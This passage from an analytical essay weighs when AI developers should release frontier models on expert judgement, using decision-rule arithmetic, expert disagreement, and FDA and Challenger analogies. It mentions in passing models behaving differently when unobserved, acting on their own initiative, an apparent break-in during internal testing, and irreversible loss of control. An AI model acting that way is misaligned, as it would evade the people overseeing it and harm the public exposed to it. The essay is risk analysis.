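Hiring such people would help with redundancy, planning and handling human error. It would help less with determining whether a model will behave well when nobody is watching, which Robinson regards as an unsolved scientific problem.

The developer's best reply is that its experts only need to judge whether more work would reduce the risk enough to be worth the delay. That is often easier than estimating the absolute risk, because it depends on particular tests and repairs. For example, a security specialist who has no idea how likely a catastrophe is may still know that a new classifier has had only three days of attack testing and that the last one failed in its second week.

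### Learning from mistakes

OpenAI bases its case for correcting errors after release on what it calls iterative deployment. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the company says it no longer expects a sudden jump to very powerful AI. It expects a series of increasingly useful systems, and thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one.

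Robinson calls this trial and error. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he wrote that the approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that their scale is growing as systems become more capable. Suppose that each release has a 10 per cent chance of a serious failure. Over 12 releases, the number he oversaw, the chance of at least one is

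1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 0.72

If the damage from a failure also doubles with each release, a failure of the twelfth model does 2,048 times as much damage as a failure of the first. The company could have learned from every minor failure and still be unprepared for the severe one. To keep the expected damage constant, it would have to halve the chance of failure with each release. The dispute is therefore about whether developers learn faster than the damage grows.

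Robinson cites a few incidents as evidence that it is growing, which fit his claim but can't establish a rate. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during an internal test, so keeping the model from the public would not have prevented it. His criticism applies to how OpenAI builds and tests models as much as to how it releases them. According to Mint, OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

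Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, now regrets helping to spread the idea of iterative deployment. In an exchange that thezvi reproduces, he accepts that developers should learn from experience what they can't learn otherwise. But he objects that they ship models with flaws they already know about, which speeds up shipping but not learning. An OpenAI employee who writes as roon replied that the approach had been a massive success, and that if AI has become too dangerous to scale much further, developers know this because of iterative deployment. Both could be right about different releases. Based on Brundage's distinction, a decision-maker could ask what the company will learn from a release that it couldn't learn from another month of testing.

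Some errors also cannot be corrected. To correct one, the company has to notice the harm in time, still control the model, and be able to stop the damage. A company that publishes the model's weights loses that control from the first day. *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, in Tom's Hardware, quotes Robinson's warning that an irreversible loss of control would do much more harm than any single nuclear meltdown.

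### When waiting pays

A simple rule brings these considerations together. The company should wait if

expected fall in the probability of harm × loss > benefit of releasing now

The benefit on the right is what people gain from having the model now rather than after the delay. If having it a month sooner is worth 1 and the worst outcome would be 10,000 times as bad, waiting a month is worthwhile if it cuts the probability of that outcome by more than 1/10,000. Suppose instead that the company releases the model only to selected users, which halves the benefit but caps the loss at 100 on the same scale.

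| Release | Benefit of a month's earlier release | Loss | Waiting pays if it cuts the probability by more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1 | 10,000 | 0.0001 |
| Restricted | 0.5 | 100 | 0.005 |

The threshold for waiting is fifty times higher for the restricted release than for general release, so a judgement far too rough to support general release may be good enough for a restricted one.

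The rule limits how long the company should wait. If there is a 2 per cent chance of a hidden fault, and the fault would have a 5 per cent chance of causing disaster, the probability of disaster is 0.001. If each month of work halves that probability, the first month reduces the expected loss by 0.0005 × 10,000 = 5, the second by 2.5, the third by 1.25 and the fourth by about 0.6. The company should wait three months and then release. Meanwhile, it could give the model to selected users, gaining 0.5 a month against an expected loss of at most 0.1.

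All of this depends on the cap holding. If a disaster under restricted release has a 1 per cent chance of exceeding the cap, perhaps because someone steals the weights, the average loss rises from 100 to 199 and the bar falls by half, to about 0.0025. The cap also has to cover what the model might do on its own initiative, which a list of approved customers does not control.

The same calculation can include competition. If a month's delay raised the chance that a less careful company causes the same disaster by 0.0002, waiting would be worthwhile only if it cut the developer's own risk by more than 0.0003. A company that cites competition as a reason to release should be willing to state its estimate of this added risk and explain where it came from.

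The rule covers when to release a model, not whether to release it at all. If no amount of work would reduce the risk, a company following the rule would never wait, even if the model were very dangerous. The company then has to compare the total benefit with the total expected loss. A 1 per cent chance of losing 10,000 is an expected loss of 100, so a model that provides a benefit of 1 a month would have to do so for more than eight years to justify its release.

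### When experts differ by a factor of 100

Suppose one expert thinks another month of work would cut the probability of disaster by 0.00001, and a second thinks it would cut it by 0.001. For a general release, the first expert values the month of work at 0.1 and the second values it at 10. The harm from the delay is 1, so the first would release now and the second would wait, and both would be following the rule correctly.

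The result depends on how the decision-maker combines their answers. The ordinary average is about 0.0005, which makes the month worth 5 and favours waiting. The geometric mean, which averages the orders of magnitude, is exactly 0.0001 and gives a tie. The ordinary average suits this rule better because it is the fall in probability she should expect if she thinks each expert equally likely to be right. If she doesn't, she should weight each answer by the chance that the expert is right, and release now only if she gives the more worried expert less than about a 9 per cent chance.

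If the panel's highest risk estimate decides whether to release, one expert could stop any release by naming a large enough number. The decision-maker needs some reason to take a high estimate seriously, such as the expert's record of scored forecasts or an account of how the harm would happen. But she can't ignore the estimate just because most of the panel disagrees.

With a restricted release, the two experts can agree on the decision even though their estimates differ by a factor of 100. The first values the month's work at 0.001 and the second at 0.1, and both figures are below the 0.5 that would be lost to the delay. Their agreement depends on both believing that the cap will hold, so that is often the most productive thing for them to argue about.

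### Medicines in an emergency

Drug regulators sometimes accept incomplete evidence. In a declared emergency, the US Food and Drug Administration can authorise an unapproved product for a serious disease if there is reason to believe it may be effective, its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks, and no adequate approved alternative is available. Full approval requires stronger evidence. The agency can later revise or revoke an emergency authorisation.

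The agency authorised the first Covid-19 vaccine this way in December 2020. The evidence was incomplete mainly because the median follow-up was only about two months, but it came from a randomised trial with around 44,000 participants. This makes it a poor precedent for releasing something on judgement alone. The closer precedent is hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that the agency authorised for Covid-19 patients in March 2020 on thin evidence. The agency revoked the authorisation less than three months later, after concluding that the drug was unlikely to work.

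A frontier developer could copy several features of the system by releasing a model to a limited group for a stated purpose, continuing to collect evidence, and giving someone else the power to withdraw permission. The case for giving Mythos Preview to defenders, who needed time to prepare for similar models, is fairly close to the case for an emergency authorisation.

The comparison does not hold for most general releases. The pandemic was killing people whether or not the vaccine makers acted, whereas AI companies have helped to create the race they cite as their emergency. An independent regulator decided on the vaccine. Doctors could also report side effects, and in April 2021 US agencies recommended pausing another Covid-19 vaccine after six cases of a rare clotting disorder in nearly seven million doses. AI developers cannot expect to detect misuse as reliably, because the people responsible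 try to hide it.

### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, had advised NASA not to launch below 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature of any previous flight. The forecast was for freezing weather, and they feared that the rubber rings sealing the booster joints would stiffen in the cold and let hot gas through.

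NASA managers challenged the evidence. Thiokol's managers then discussed it privately, overruled the engineers and approved the launch. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later told the presidential commission on the accident that he and his colleagues had been expected to prove the launch unsafe, when normally they had to show it was safe.

They couldn't prove it that night, partly because the discussion concentrated on flights in which the rings had suffered damage. These had taken place in both cold and warm weather. The commission looked at the undamaged flights too, and found damage on all four of the flights at 63°F or below but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven with damage is

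35 / 10,626 ≈ 0.003

or about one in 300. Somebody picked that dividing line after seeing the data, so the true figure is less striking, but the pattern was strong. The engineers' judgement was better than the argument they managed to make for it in one evening. A short delay would have let them improve the argument, and would probably have brought warmer weather as well.

The Challenger decision is much like the GPT-4o launch, in which testers felt uneasy and managers didn't wait to find out why. The comparison is weaker when an AI expert can't say what she is worried about. Boisjoly and his colleagues had a physical mechanism for the failure they feared and a temperature above which they would agree to launch. An expert who only says that a model "feels wrong" gives the company no way to know when to stop waiting. People remember the engineers' objection because the shuttle was lost, and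 much less is known about objections to flights that landed safely. Challenger is good evidence against making experts prove danger, but it doesn't show how often their warnings are right.

### Why holding back needs less evidence

Judgement justifies a short delay much more easily than it justifies a release. A company that delays can still release the model next month, but it may be unable to undo harm caused by a release. The evidence on expertise also suggests that experienced people are better at noticing problems than at confirming that there are none. And an expert who advises delay is usually telling her employer something unwelcome, so commercial pressure is less likely to explain her advice.

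Under the decision rule, a worry can justify investigation even if it is unlikely to be right. Suppose testers are uneasy about an update. The harm they sense would be a loss of 20 units if it were real, and a week's investigation would be a loss of 0.25 units. If the investigation would find and fix the problem, it is worth doing as long as such worries are right more than once in 80 times. To release without investigating, the decision-maker would need good reason to think the testers are right less often than that.

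The advantage shrinks as the delay gets longer. At 0.25 a week, a fifty-week delay loses 12.5, and the experts would have to be right more than 60 per cent of the time to justify it. Unease can justify a brief hold, but after a few weeks the experts should be able to name a fault, a missing test or a weak safeguard. Anthropic's hold of November 2026 met that standard, because the company said that its misuse classifiers weren't good enough. Holding a model back can also be dangerous if it would help defenders fix flaws that attackers are about to find.

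Karnofsky says he felt enormous pressure to find that Anthropic's models had not crossed certain thresholds, because under the company's earlier policy, declaring that one had could have forced a long pause. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls as a result. But people may become less willing to find a model dangerous if that finding automatically has ruinous consequences. This is a good argument for short holds that staff can trigger without much disruption, and for keeping the people who assess the risk separate from those who would answer for the lost revenue. It is a weaker argument for having no rule, because the pressure to release would remain.

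### Risks to people who never agreed

Expertise can help people estimate a risk, but it doesn't give them the authority to accept that risk for others. A patient offered a product under emergency authorisation can usually refuse it, but someone whose hospital loses power in an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have used the model. Luiza Jarovsky, quoted by thezvi, complains that AI companies are making the public bear far too much risk for something people could do without.

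No developer could get everyone's consent, and a rule that let one person's refusal block a release would also prevent anyone from building a road or flying a plane over a town. Societies permit activities that endanger bystanders when the risk is small, the benefits are widely shared and a public authority sets the limits. A release on judgement can sometimes meet the first two conditions. A 1 in 10,000 chance that a model contributes to 1,000 deaths adds almost nothing to any one person's risk. If the model killed everyone, nobody would survive to learn from the mistake, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of that would give each person a risk similar to an American's chance of dying on the roads in a year.

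Greenblatt's standard shows that much of the choice lies outside anyone's technical expertise. He guessed that a 0.25 per cent risk would be roughly acceptable on typical moral views, after considering, among other things, the people who die of old age while the world waits for better technology. He is also sympathetic to 1 per cent, and no experiment on a model could show which figure is right. If the catastrophe killed all eight billion people, the higher figure would mean 60 million more expected deaths than the lower one.

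He also holds that a company is just as much to blame for a disaster even if others would have caused the same one. If three people shoot someone at the same moment, he argues, each has committed murder. On that view, the competition argument might show that releasing a model makes the world safer overall, but it wouldn't make the remaining danger acceptable to the people exposed to it.

The third condition is largely unmet. California's law sets no maximum level of risk, and the EU code lets developers choose their own criteria, so a company that releases a model on its experts' judgement is also deciding how much risk the public will bear. It can make that decision easier to challenge by publishing, before release, the level of risk it accepted and its reasons. Restricting access exposes fewer people, but the selected users cannot consent for anyone else who is exposed.
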